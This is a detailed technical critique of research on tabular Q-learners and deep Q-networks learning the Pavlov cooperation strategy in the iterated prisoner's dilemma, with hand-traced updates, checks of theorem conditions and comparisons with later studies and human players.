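A designer can set the starting values by first letting the learner play against a random opponent, as Bertrand and colleagues suggest, rather than choosing them directly. This opponent cooperates half the time, whatever happened before. Defecting against it earns (3.8 + 2)/2 = 2.9 a round on average, and cooperating earns (3.6 + 1.8)/2 = 2.7. The best policy is to always defect, which is worth 2.9/0.4 = 7.25. Cooperating once and then always defecting is worth 2.7 + 0.6 × 7.25 = 7.05. The learned table therefore has 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in all four situations.

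When this learner starts playing against a copy of itself, the values in its Q-table are too high because the copy defects every time.

| Round | Last round | Both play | Payoff | Entry updated | Change | Estimate for the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DD | D | 2 | Q(DD, D) | 7.250 → 7.160 | 7.050 |
| 2 | DD | D | 2 | Q(DD, D) | 7.160 → 7.074 | 7.050 |
| 3 | DD | D | 2 | Q(DD, D) | 7.074 → 6.991 | 7.050 |
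| 4 | DD | C | 3.6 | Q(DD, C) | 7.050 → 7.140 | 6.991 |
| 5 | CC | D | 2 | Q(CC, D) | 7.250 → 7.153 | 7.050 |
| 6 | DD | C | 3.6 | Q(DD, C) | 7.140 → 7.215 | 6.991 |
| 7 | CC | D | 2 | Q(CC, D) | 7.153 → 7.071 | 7.050 |
| 8 | DD | C | 3.6 | Q(DD, C) | 7.215 → 7.278 | 6.991 |
| 9 | CC | D | 2 | Q(CC, D) | 7.071 → 7.001 | 7.050 |
| 10 | DD | C | 3.6 | Q(DD, C) | 7.278 → 7.333 | 6.991 |
| 11 | CC | C | 3.6 | Q(CC, C) | 7.050 → 7.128 | 7.001 |

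In round 1, the target is 2 + 0.6 × 7.25 = 6.35, and the estimate for defecting after DD moves a tenth of the way from 7.25 toward it. After three such updates the estimate is below 7.05, and the learner switches to lose-shift. In round 4, both copies cooperate for the first time. The target is 3.6 + 0.6 × 7.25 = 7.95, so the estimate for cooperating after DD rises. In round 5, the target for defecting after CC is 2 + 0.6 × 7.14 = 6.284, so that estimate falls. After three updates of each kind, the estimate for defecting after CC is below 7.05, and the learner has reached Pavlov after nine rounds. From round 11 onward, Q(CC, C) rises steadily toward 9.

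This start, which is recommended in the paper, doesn't meet the printed conditions. The second condition requires Q(DD, C) to be below 6.5, but it is 7.05. It also requires Q(DD, D) to be below Q(CC, C), but Q(DD, D) is 7.25 and Q(CC, C) is 7.05. The conditions are therefore sufficient for reaching Pavlov but not necessary. According to a figure caption in the paper, the learner does not achieve Pavlov if any one of the conditions fails. That may be true of the starts in the figure, but this start shows that it is not true in general.

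The violation does no harm because the proof's argument for phase 2 needs Q(DD, D) to be below Q(CC, C) only after the learner has switched to lose-shift. By then Q(DD, D) has fallen to 6.991, so the requirement holds even though it failed at the start. For a learner without exploration, the same argument works whenever Q(CC, C) starts between 6.5 and 9 and Q(DD, C) starts above 5 and no higher than Q(CC, C), so the upper limit of 6.5 on Q(DD, C) is unnecessary.

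### The temptation payoff never enters an update

Every payoff in the hand-traced run is either 2 or 3.6, as in any run without exploration that starts from DD. Both copies use the same table, and after DD they look up the same situation, so they choose the same action. The next situation is then CC or DD, where they again choose the same action. They therefore never reach CD or DC, and neither the temptation payoff of 3.8 nor the lone cooperator's 1.8 appears in an update.

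The learner is therefore solving an easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma. In effect, it controls both players and chooses between mutual defection, which earns 2, and mutual cooperation, which earns 3.6. The only difficulty is getting the learner to try cooperating, and the optimistic starting values ensure that it does.

If the partner defected again in round 4, the learner would earn 1.8 from cooperating. Its target would be 1.8 + 0.6 × 7.25 = 6.15, and its estimate for cooperating would fall from 7.05 to 6.96. That is below the 6.991 for defecting, so after this one attempt the learner would go back to defecting after DD. In self-play, the first attempt succeeds because the copy also cooperates in that round.

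It follows that the learner would end up cooperating even in games where it shouldn't. Bertrand and colleagues assume throughout that γ is high enough for Pavlov to be an equilibrium, but their proof for the learner without exploration never uses this assumption. Two variations on the hand-traced run, each starting from the table learned against a random opponent, show what happens without it:

- With γ = 0, only the one-round incentives remain. The starting values are 2.9 for defecting and 2.7 for cooperating. The first flip again comes after three updates and the second after six more, and the learner again reaches Pavlov.
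- With the textbook payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0) and γ = 0.6, Pavlov is not an equilibrium. The starting values are 7.5 and 6. The first flip comes after nine updates and the second after 16 more, and the learner reaches Pavlov here as well.

In both cases, a deviation test would show that defecting increases a player's payoff. The gain would be 0.2 in the first case. In the second, the defector would gain 5 − 3 = 2 at once and lose 0.6 × (3 − 1) = 1.2 in the next round, for a net gain of 0.8. The learner never learns this because its training never includes a round in which only one copy defects.

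The punishment in the final policy has a similar origin. In the hand-traced run, the four entries for CD and DC, the situations in which Pavlov punishes, still have their starting values of 7.25 and 7.05 at the end. The learner defects there because it started out defecting everywhere and those values never changed. Nothing in the training taught it to punish, but its frozen policy would still pass the deviation test with the same −0.76 as any other pair of Pavlov players, and it would be an equilibrium.

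The temptation payoff has an indirect influence when the starting table comes from play against a random opponent, because its value, 3.8, is part of the average that produces 7.25. If a designer sets the starting values by hand, even this influence disappears.

The first theorem proves that a learner can leave the always-defect strategy without exploring, and it identifies which estimates drive the change. It doesn't show that the learner found the later punishment to outweigh the gain from defecting. Learning that requires exploration, which lets the two copies act differently. The theorem is therefore limited evidence about cooperation between agents with opposed interests.

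### The theorem with exploration

The second theorem covers an ε-greedy learner, with each copy exploring independently. The starting conditions are the same, and ε must be small enough for Pavlov to be consistent with its own Q-values. For any chosen failure probability δ, the theorem says that if

α ≤ C log(1/ε) / log(1/δ),

where C is a constant that does not depend on α, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner reaches "Pavlov or lose-shift" within a number of rounds proportional to 1/α.

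Rearranging the inequality gives a failure probability of ε^(C/α). Halving the learning rate squares this probability, so a 10 percent chance of failure becomes 1 percent. Smaller steps help because each exploratory move then distorts the estimates less, while the systematic drift that produces the flips still accumulates, though more slowly.

The proof treats exploration as an occasional disturbance to the path described above:

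1. It bounds the chance that at least one copy explores in more than k of the first T rounds.
2. It bounds the size of a single update. No estimate can move by more than α × 2/(1 − γ) in one round, where 2 is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. At γ = 0.6 this is 5α.
3. If few rounds involve exploration, the estimates that should stay still therefore move only slightly, and Q(DD, D) still falls far enough for the first flip.
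4. A similar argument covers lose-shift, where two estimates change in alternation.

The bounds are very loose. If defecting starts only 0.2 ahead of cooperating in the situations other than DD, as in the hand-traced run, the proof needs α below 0.01 to guarantee that a single exploratory round doesn't upset this order. That is a tenth of the value used in most of the simulations. The bound in step 1 is looser still. With ε = 0.01, the chance of at most five exploratory rounds in the first 100 is about 98 percent, but the proof's lower bound, 1 − 2^T (2ε)^(k+1), is a huge negative number and so guarantees nothing.

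The last step of the proof also requires ε to be below a limit that does not depend on α, a condition missing from the theorem's inequality. The paper's verbal summary is more accurate in stating that sufficiently small α and ε can achieve any desired probability of success. The theorem shows that cooperation survives a little exploration, but it can't be used to predict how often cooperation will survive with a particular experiment's settings.

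The phrase "Pavlov or lose-shift" also makes the result weaker than it first appears, because lose-shift is not an equilibrium and earns much less than Pavlov. The paper's introduction and the poster both describe the learner as reaching Pavlov, but the theorem would still hold if it reached only lose-shift. According to the appendix, exploratory moves can send a learner from lose-shift back to always defect, from which it may return to lose-shift. The authors argue that these returns can bring the second flip closer, but they give no bound on how long this cycle lasts.

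In the hand-traced run, the margin around the second flip is narrow. After round 9, the value of cooperating after CC is only 0.05 higher than that of defecting. If the first copy explores by defecting in round 11, it earns 3.8 and the target is 3.8 + 0.6 × 7.25 = 8.15. This raises Q(CC, D) from 7.001 to about 7.116, above the 7.05 for cooperating, so the learner returns to lose-shift. The setback is usually temporary because lose-shift lowers Q(CC, D) again. If the learner gets through the first few rounds of Pavlov, Q(CC, C) soon rises enough to widen the margin.

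Exploration also brings the temptation payoff into the updates. Once the learner has seen enough exploratory defections and their consequences, its estimates under Pavlov after CC settle near 9 for cooperating and 8.24 for defecting, if ε is very small. The difference of 0.76 matches the deviation test's result for two Pavlov players. With the textbook payoffs, the learner would find from the same experience that defecting is better, and Pavlov would not last. Exploration thus makes cooperation harder to reach and keep, but cooperation that persists under it is better evidence that the learner has taken the incentive to defect into account.

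The theorem guarantees only that the learner reaches a policy, not that it keeps it. With a fixed learning rate and constant exploration, an unlucky series of exploratory moves can always reverse the order of two estimates. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure the share of time that learners with separate tables spend in each pair of policies, instead of asking where they converge.

### Simulations with exploration

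Bertrand and colleagues ran the ε-greedy learner with α = 0.1 and exploration rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, averaging over 100 runs. At 0.01, the estimates followed almost the same path as without exploration. As exploration increased, fewer runs led to cooperation. At least one copy explores in about 2 percent of rounds when the rate is 0.01 and in 19 percent when it is 0.10, so describing exploration as a rare disturbance to a fixed path is much more accurate at the lowest rate than at the highest.

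They then varied the learning rate and the exploration rate together. For each combination, they ran the learner 100 times from an optimistic start, for 2,000 iterations each, and recorded the share of runs that learned a cooperative strategy. Smaller values of either parameter led to cooperation more often, which is consistent with the theorem. At ε = 0.2, no run learned to cooperate. The percentages may include runs that learned lose-shift, which counts as cooperative under the theorem. If so, they overstate how often the learner reached Pavlov.

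Bertrand and colleagues attribute the failure at ε = 0.2 to Pavlov no longer being a stable point there. But by their own formula, Pavlov remains an equilibrium at γ = 0.6 until ε reaches about 0.25. At ε = 0.2, the value of cooperating after CC is still about 0.12 higher than that of defecting. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) independently derives the exact condition for Pavlov to be stable under Q-learning with exploration, in a game that matches the running example if one adds 2 to every payoff. Its ε is twice that of Bertrand and colleagues, so the relevant value is 0.4. Pavlov is stable there if γ is above about 0.38, so it is also stable by this condition at the 0.6 used in the simulations.

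A likelier explanation, at least for the larger learning rates, is that Pavlov remains stable on average but the margin is too small to withstand the noise. Suppose the estimates have settled at their Pavlov values with α = 0.1, and the partner defects by accident after CC. At ε = 0.2, this lowers the estimate for cooperating by about 0.19, more than the margin of 0.12, and the partner explores in one round out of five. At ε = 0.01, a similar accident lowers the estimate by about 0.27, but the margin is 0.72, so the learner would stop cooperating only after about three accidents in quick succession, and accidents are 20 times rarer.

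With a small learning rate a single accident matters much less, so something else may be preventing cooperation there, possibly exploration lowering the optimistic starting values. While the copies are mostly defecting, a learner with ε = 0.2 still cooperates in a fifth of rounds, usually against a partner that defects, so its estimate for cooperating falls along with its estimate for defecting. If the estimate for cooperating falls quickly enough, the first flip never happens. The published percentages can't separate these explanations, because they don't distinguish failed runs that never left always defect from those that reached Pavlov and lost it.

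The paper also varies the incentive to cooperate, g, from 1.75 to 1.9 for the learner without exploration. Cooperation came sooner at higher values. Raising g increases the payoff from mutual cooperation and shrinks the one-round gain from defecting, which is 2 − g. That gain never enters the updates, so the faster learning must come from the higher payoff for mutual cooperation or from the starting values.

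## Replacing the table with a deep Q-network

The proof that a tabular learner can move from always defect to Pavlov assumes that the designer chooses the starting values, that each update changes a single entry and uses only the latest round, and that the current table supplies the estimate of future payoffs. None of this holds for a deep Q-network (DQN), which starts from random weights, uses the same weights for every situation, trains on batches of stored rounds, and estimates future payoffs with a second network that lags behind the first. Bertrand and colleagues trained a DQN in self-play, and it also reached Pavlov. But they made all these changes at once, along with changes to the discount factor and exploration schedule, so the effect of any single change has to be inferred from the update rules rather than measured.

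### Random weights instead of chosen values

An untrained network usually returns estimates close to 0, with small random differences between situations. Its first policy could therefore be any of the 16, whereas the theorem assumes the learner starts from always defect. Estimates near 0 are also pessimistic in the g = 1.8 game, where permanent defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 at γ = 0.8, the value listed for the DQN. A defecting learner's estimate would rise toward 10 instead of falling, so it would keep preferring defection.

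Bertrand and colleagues note that it is hard to choose weights that satisfy the theorem's conditions, so they first train the network against a random player. A simpler remedy would be to shift the payoffs. Subtracting 2.8 from each turns 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8 into 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. The incentives stay the same because every policy loses the same amount per round. But permanent defection is now worth −4 and permanent cooperation 4, so estimates near 0 are now optimistic. Whether a new network is optimistic therefore depends on where the designer puts zero on the payoff scale, a choice with no strategic meaning.

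Tabular learners can also cooperate from random starting values, at least when exploration continues. Meylahn and Schäfer draw these values uniformly between the lowest and highest payoffs, with the estimates rescaled to payoff units. Their learners have separate tables and never stop exploring, and at some settings they spend most of their time in cooperative policies.

### Updates that spill over

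In a network, the update that lowers Q(DD, D) may also lower Q(DD, C). How much this hinders the first flip depends on how closely the two estimates move together and on their initial values.

Suppose that whenever the estimate for defecting falls, spillover lowers the estimate for cooperating by a fraction k as much. Full pretraining against a random player at γ = 0.8 would give estimates of 14.5 for defecting and 14.3 for cooperating. This gap of 0.2 closes once the estimate for defecting has fallen by 0.2/(1 − k), which is 0.4 for k = 0.5 and 2 for k = 0.9. The estimate can fall by 4.5 before it reaches 10, so spillover would prevent the flip only if k were above about 0.96. With estimates that start this high, spillover is more likely to delay cooperation than to block it. But if the estimate for defecting started at 11 with the same gap, it could fall by only 1, and a k of 0.8 would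 be enough to block the flip.

Updating a network's estimate for one situation can also change its estimates for others, which could help the copies learn Pavlov. While they defect after DD, the estimate for defecting there falls, and this may also lower the estimate for defecting after CC. That would bring the second flip, to cooperating after CC, closer before the learner has any experience of CC. But the same updates may just as easily lower the estimates for defecting after CD and DC, where Pavlov has to defect. A network can therefore start cooperating after CD or DC, which the tabular learner in the proof never does.

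Pavlov is also harder to represent with shared weights. Suppose a network receives the two previous moves as two numbers and has no hidden layer. Its preference for cooperating is then a constant plus one contribution from each player's move. Under Pavlov, this preference must be positive after CC and DD and negative after CD and DC. That is impossible, because the CC and DD preferences have the same sum as the CD and DC preferences. Always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and lose-shift don't have this problem. A hidden layer solves it, and the network in the experiment has 32 hidden units, far more than it needs to represent Pavlov. Training may still take the network through simpler policies first.

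### Old rounds in the memory

With experience replay, a DQN keeps updating its estimate for an action it has stopped taking, whereas tabular Q-learning leaves that estimate unchanged. The DQN samples old rounds in which it took the action and recomputes their targets using its current estimates of future reward. As those estimates fall, its estimate for cooperating falls too.

The payoffs in those rounds stay as they were, though, and this could push the learner toward cooperation. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 cooperations and 1,000 defections after DD, all from play against a random partner. The cooperations earned 2.7 on average and the defections 2.9. The learner then meets its own copy and both defect, so every new round adds a defection that earned 2. After about 290 such rounds, the average payoff from defecting has dropped below 2.7, and cooperating looks better. In this example,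 a long memory has the same effect as an optimistic starting value. A short memory would not, because the only cooperations in it would soon be exploratory ones against a copy that nearly always defects, and these earn about 1.8, compared with about 2 for defecting.

Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, list replay buffers and unstable function approximation among the features that can produce apparent cooperation without a strategic cause. The example fits their concern, since the learner would first cooperate because of payoffs it earned against an opponent it no longer faces. The final policy may still have a strategic cause, because a learner can start cooperating by accident and then learn from later rounds that defecting lowers its payoff.

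Large batches also reduce noise. In the tabular runs, a single exploratory defection by the partner can move an estimate by more than the margin that keeps Pavlov stable. In a batch of 16,384 rounds, a partner that explores 1 percent of the time makes about 160 accidental moves, none of which matters much alone. This should make Pavlov easier to maintain, but it could also make always defect harder to leave, since noise sometimes pushes learners out of defection. Meylahn and Schäfer cite work by Barfuss and Meylahn in which fluctuations helped cooperation in a batched form of Q-learning, so larger batches could either help or hurt cooperation overall.

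### A slowly moving target network

The target network changes the speed of learning but not which policies can last. Once learning has settled, the two networks give the same values, so the targets are the same as they would be with one network.

In Bertrand and colleagues' settings, the target network moves 1 percent of the way toward the learning network at each step. If the learning network always fits its targets perfectly, then under permanent defection or permanent cooperation, the distance between an estimate and its long-run value is multiplied by 1 − 0.01 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.998 at each step, so it halves about every 350 steps. With a table and a learning rate of 0.1, halving the distance would take about 34 updates.

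The target network's delay could help by keeping future values steady while the policy changes, making the learner less likely to switch back and forth between always defect and lose-shift. It could also hinder the learner, because the first mutual cooperation yields a payoff of 3.6 immediately, but the value of the cooperative rounds that follow enters the estimates only as the target network updates.

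### The experiment

Bertrand and colleagues used a two-layer network with 32 hidden units. They first trained it against a random player, then let it play against itself while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. Each of the five runs took three hours on one graphics processor.

| | Tabular runs with exploration | DQN runs |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Exploration in self-play | Constant within a run | From 0.5 to 0.01, with a decay setting of 600 steps |
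| Rounds used per update | The latest one | 16,384 from memory |
| Memory capacity | None | 1,000,000 rounds |
| Source of future values | The current table | A target network that moves 1 percent per step |
| Length | 2,000 iterations in the parameter sweep | 10,000 iterations |
| Number of runs | 100 per setting | 5 |

Pretraining lasts 500 iterations according to the paper's text and 600 according to its list of hyperparameters. The list also gives the optimiser (stochastic gradient descent) and the error measure (the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors), but not the learning rate, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess it.

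Learning to cooperate was easier for the DQN than for the table because γ was 0.8 rather than 0.6. Pavlov's one-round punishment lowers a defector's discounted payoff by 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 at γ = 0.8, compared with 0.96 at γ = 0.6, while the immediate gain from defecting is 0.2 in both cases. With exploration at 0.01, the advantage of cooperating after CC grows from about 0.72 to 1.03. A tabular run at γ = 0.8 with the same falling exploration would have been a fairer comparison.

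How long the memory keeps old rounds depends on how many rounds each iteration adds. If each adds one, the memory never fills, and the pretraining rounds against the random player stay in it throughout training. But then all of training would produce fewer rounds than a single batch contains. The batch size makes more sense if the program plays many games in parallel. If each iteration adds 16,384 rounds, the memory replaces all its contents about every 61 iterations. The pretraining rounds would then be gone early in self-play, while the copies were still exploring heavily, and old payoffs would be unlikely to explain changes thousands of iterations later.

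### A different path to the same policy

Bertrand and colleagues tracked the probability of cooperating in each of the four situations and averaged it over the runs. The network began to cooperate first after CD, where it had cooperated and its partner had defected, then after DD, and then after CC. Around iteration 6,000 it went back to defecting after CD, which left it with Pavlov.

| | Table, as in the proof | DQN |
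|---|---|---|
| Start | Always defect | Always defect |
| First change | Cooperates after DD | Cooperates after CD |
| Second change | Cooperates after CC | Cooperates after DD |
| Third change | None | Cooperates after CC |
| Last change | None | Defects after CD again |
| End | Pavlov | Pavlov |

Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that the order differs but stress that the resulting policy is the same. The order matters, though, because the proof explains cooperation by a particular sequence of flips. That sequence relies on the learner continuing to defect after CD, which the DQN did not do. The experiment is evidence that a self-play DQN can end up at Pavlov, but not that it gets there by the mechanism in the theorem.

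Spillover might explain the different start. After full pretraining, the estimated value of defecting is 0.2 higher than that of cooperating in all four situations. As the estimates for defecting fall together, small fitting errors could determine which situation switches to favoring cooperation first. This guess fits the reported order, but replay or the heavy early exploration might explain it equally well.

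Bertrand and colleagues mention no change in what the network does after DC. If it defects there throughout, then after the third change, just before iteration 6,000, it cooperates in every situation except after DC. Two copies with this policy cooperate until one defects while exploring. The defector is then in DC and defects again, while its partner is in CD and cooperates again, and this continues until either copy explores again. With exploration at 0.01, these spells start in about 2 percent of cooperative rounds and end in about 2 percent of one-sided rounds, so the copies would spend roughly half their time with one exploiting the other.

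These copies would fail a deviation test even though they cooperate with each other. At γ = 0.8, a player that defects once from mutual cooperation and then follows its own policy earns 3.8 in every round from then on, a discounted return of 19, compared with 18 for continued cooperation. Only the last change, back to defecting after CD, introduces an effective punishment. With two Pavlov players at the same γ, a forced defection changes the defector's return by 0.2 − 1.28 = −1.08 relative to continued cooperation.

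The last change also makes sense as a response to experience. A copy in CD that keeps cooperating earns 1.8 a round, for a discounted total of 9 if the exploitation never ends. If it defects instead, it earns 2, play moves to DD, and both copies cooperate from then on, for a discounted total of 2 + 0.8 × 18 = 16.4. One-sided rounds would be common at this stage, so the network would have plenty of data to learn the difference.

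The DQN result is stronger evidence that punishment can be learned than the theorem without exploration. The table in that proof never reaches CD or DC, and its punishment is left over from the always-defect start. The DQN lost half of its punishment during training and then regained it, in a setting where exploration produced rounds in which only one player defected. This also answers part of Pai and colleagues' concern. They want evidence that behaviour depends on past moves in a way that deters defection, and in a game with four situations, the four cooperation probabilities show this directly. How the network came to cooperate remains unexplained.

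### Do the theorem's conditions hold?

Pretraining is supposed to give the network the optimistic values that the theorem requires. At γ = 0.8, the boundaries in the theorem's conditions are 10 for permanent defection, (2 + 0.8 × 3.6)/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 13.56 for alternation that begins with defection, and 18 for permanent cooperation. The printed conditions require Q(DD, C) to be between 10 and 13.56, Q(CC, C) to be between 13.56 and 18, and Q(DD, D) to be below Q(CC, C).

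If pretraining runs to completion, every estimate for cooperating is 14.3 and every estimate for defecting is 14.5. Two of the requirements then fail, because Q(DD, C) exceeds its ceiling of 13.56 and Q(DD, D) exceeds Q(CC, C). The same two fail at γ = 0.6.

A tabular learner would reach Pavlov despite these failures. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration, Q(DD, D) falls from 14.5 to 14.24 in three rounds, and the first flip follows. After six more rounds of lose-shift, Q(CC, D) has fallen to 14.25, below the 14.3 for cooperating, so the learner plays Pavlov. This takes the same number of rounds as at γ = 0.6.

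A bigger problem is that the network's estimates may never have reached 14.3. Suppose they start near 0, the target network moves 1 percent of the way toward the learning network per iteration, and the learning network fits its targets perfectly. Suppose also that averaging the networks' weights averages their estimates. Then 600 iterations of pretraining bring the estimate for defecting to only about 11.0 and the estimate for cooperating to about 10.8. With 500 iterations, they are about 10.2 and 10.0. If the learning network fit its targets more slowly, the estimates would be even lower.

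A table without exploration would not reach Pavlov if its values started near 11. Q(DD, D) would fall below 10.8 on its way to 10, so the learner would switch to lose-shift. But Q(CC, D) would then rise toward 13.56, well above the 10.8 for cooperating after CC. The learner would therefore never switch to cooperating after CC, and would alternate between cooperation and defection forever.

If the pretrained values were near 14.3, the network started from values that would lead a table to Pavlov, and the theorem's mechanism could have contributed despite the different order. If they were near 11, something else must have produced cooperation after CC, perhaps the exploration at the start of self-play or the network's shared weights. Bertrand and colleagues plot the network's cooperation probabilities, but its Q-values cannot be recovered from them. Recording the eight Q-values at the end of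 pretraining would show which case applies.

### One algorithm and a broader claim

The abstract of the 2025 paper describes the theoretical results as robust across "a broader class of deep learning algorithms". The supporting experiment tests only one algorithm, DQN, with one network size, one set of payoffs and one list of settings. The introduction is closer to the evidence, since it refers only to deep Q-learning. Bertrand and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to future work and name self-play as a major limitation of their analysis. The abstract of the paper's first version, *Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023), makes no claim about deep learning.

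The five runs show that a DQN can reach Pavlov, but give only a rough idea of how often it does. They also provide little evidence about which parts of the design are necessary. Testing that would require changing one component at a time, for example by using a very short memory or skipping pretraining.

A later study, *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026), also trained DQNs in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, though it was not a replication. Each of 32 agents had its own DQN and played against its neighbours on a graph. On randomly wired graphs where each pair of agents had more than a 20 percent chance of being connected, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Cooperation was more common on sparser graphs, where agents had fewer partners.

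Several of the study's design choices matter for the comparison with a table. The agents discarded their stored rounds after every update, because old rounds no longer reflected how the others were playing. This removes the influence of a long memory, but Son and colleagues did not measure the effect of replay by running a version that kept the old rounds. They also centred the payoffs on zero, at 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3, so that the initial policies would be evenly split between cooperation and defection. With their discount factor of 0.99, permanent defection is worth −20, so a new network's estimates, which start near 0, are very optimistic. Most runs on the denser graphs ended in defection despite these optimistic estimates.

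The graph experiments don't contradict Bertrand and colleagues' result. Each agent saw only its opponent's previous move and not its own, so it could not tell CC from DC, or CD from DD. Pavlov requires those distinctions, so these agents could not learn it with any algorithm. Their partners also changed from round to round, so a defector would often meet someone other than the agent it had just exploited. The study shows that a DQN with optimistic estimates can still end up defecting, but its setup differs from Bertrand and colleagues' in the partners and the available information as well as the learner.

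## Shared copies, separate learners and unfamiliar partners

Bertrand and colleagues' table and their DQN both learned to cooperate with copies of themselves. Whether such cooperation would survive with other partners depends on which of three situations the agents are in:

- Self-play: one policy, with one set of parameters, plays both sides. Every update changes both players at once.
- Separate learners: each agent has its own parameters and makes its own updates, but the agents train against each other.
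- Unfamiliar partners: a trained policy meets one that it did not train with. Either policy may be frozen or may keep learning.

The pricing agents of Calvano and colleagues were separate learners, and their profits fell sharply in the third situation, when they met new partners.

### Why separate learners can miss each other

Copies that share a table switch to cooperation in the same round, but separate learners can switch at different times. For example, if each player in the hand-traced run (γ = 0.6, α = 0.1) had its own table, the first learner's estimate for defecting after DD could fall to 6.991, below its 7.05 for cooperating, while the second learner's was one update behind, at 7.074. The first learner would then cooperate alone, earn 1.8 and go straight back to defecting. The second would earn the temptation payoff of 3.8, which would raise its estimate for defecting to about 7.18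 and leave it two mutual defections away from switching instead of one. If neither explored, the first learner would cooperate again three rounds later, while the second was still defecting.

For separate learners, the temptation payoff therefore discourages cooperation from the first attempt. Cooperation is also harder to reach because the two learners can hold different policies, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs, including some in which one player keeps exploiting the other.

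### How noise can favour Pavlov

Tabular learners with separate tables can overcome this problem, and randomness seems to help. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied two such learners in the prisoner's dilemma with one-round memory. The learners used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning whose target averages over the learner's possible next actions, including exploratory ones, instead of assuming it will take the best one. The reward was 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and 1.25 or 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator.

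They first removed all sampling noise, so that each learner updated toward the exact average outcome against its partner's current policy. When both learners jumped straight to their best replies, at most 4 of the 256 policy pairs led to Pavlov. When the learners instead took smaller steps, with learning and exploration rates below 0.1, up to 40–50 percent of random starting values led to Pavlov.

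Barfuss and Meylahn then put the noise back. Both learners held their policies fixed for a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, then updated on that batch. More than 80 percent of 1,000 runs ended in Pavlov, after about 100,000 rounds. The shares of runs in always defect and grim trigger rose at first and then fell, while the share in Pavlov kept growing. They hypothesize that chance fluctuations can knock learners out of any of the three equilibria, but do so least often with Pavlov. They leave the theory to later work.

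The result held for a large proportion of the settings they tried, though an exploration rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation. Batch sizes from 1,000 to 10,000 had no consistent effect, which slightly reduces the concern that the much larger batches in Bertrand and colleagues' DQN experiment could keep learners stuck in defection.

### Predicting how much of the time learners cooperate

Meylahn and Schäfer predict which policies separate tabular learners will play most of the time if they never stop exploring. They base the prediction on how easily noise can reverse the order of two Q-values. For each equilibrium, they find the situation with the smallest gap between the Q-values of the better and worse actions. They expect the learners to spend most of their time in the equilibrium where this smallest gap is largest.

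The running example shows how this works when exploration is very rare. Under always defect, cooperating once costs 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 in every situation, so the margin is 0.2. Under Pavlov, the smallest margin is the one after CC, which is 1.6γ − 0.2. Pavlov has the larger margin when

1.6γ − 0.2 > 0.2, or γ > 0.25.

This is twice the 0.125 at which Pavlov becomes an equilibrium. Between the two values, Pavlov is an equilibrium but always defect is harder to displace. For general payoffs, with T for temptation, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for the lone cooperator, the higher value without exploration is (T + P − R − S)/(R − P).

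Exploration raises the boundary, which may explain why no run of Bertrand and colleagues' self-play learner cooperated at ε = 0.2, although Pavlov is an equilibrium there. Once ε is converted between the two definitions, Meylahn and Schäfer's formula puts the boundary at about 0.76, well above the 0.6 in that experiment. Pavlov's margin is 0.12, compared with 0.2 for always defect. The formula is for separate learners, but the margins are the same in self-play.

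To test the rule, Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, with ten runs of 200 million rounds each from different starting values. They called a combination cooperative if cooperative policies took up more than half of the time the learners spent in five common policy pairs. The rule predicted the outcome with macro F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95. This score balances misses against false alarms and averages over both outcomes, so always predicting defection would score at most 0.5.

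That is impressive for a rule that ignores the learning rate and the size of the fluctuations, but its predictions have two limits. First, lose-shift counts as cooperative, although two copies playing each other cooperate only half the time. A second measure, based on the moves themselves, avoids this problem. Second, the main simulations use learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1, because at lower rates the runs often still depended on their starting values after 200 million rounds. Many experiments that report cooperation use those lower rates or gradually reduce exploration to zero.

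### Q-learners compared with people

Fading exploration can change the outcome considerably, as a comparison with human players shows. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of separate tabular Q-learners in 12 versions of the prisoner's dilemma, with 1,000 runs of each. A player received 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 12 for cooperating against a defector and 25 for mutual defection, while the reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48. Training normally ended once neither policy had changed for 100 million rounds, and the researchers then measured cooperation over 1,000 more rounds. The human data came from earlier laboratory experiments and from 240 new participants.

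The table gives cooperation rates in percent, with the Q-learners first and people second.

| Discount factor | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0.4 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.90 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more in all 12 versions, and significantly more in eight. The human averages include the rounds in which people were still learning, whereas the Q-learners had finished training. But the Q-learners' rates depend heavily on how much they are set to explore. When they explored about 50 times as much before exploration faded, they cooperated slightly more than people at a discount factor of 0.95 and R of 40 or 48, but still much less in most other versions.

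Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary, which is for learners that never stop exploring, evidently doesn't carry over to learners that do stop. With the R = 40 payoffs, the boundary is (50 + 25 − 40 − 12)/(40 − 25) ≈ 1.5, so always defect should dominate at any discount factor. But the learners with extra exploration, which did eventually stop exploring, cooperated about 85 percent of the time at a discount factor of 0.95.

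Kasberger and colleagues also classified the final policies. Where the Q-learners cooperated often, they mostly used Pavlov, tit-for-tat and lose-shift, while people relied on tit-for-tat and grim trigger. At R = 48, lose-shift was the Q-learners' most common policy at the two highest discount factors. It became common enough that cooperation fell when the discount factor rose from 0.90 to 0.95.

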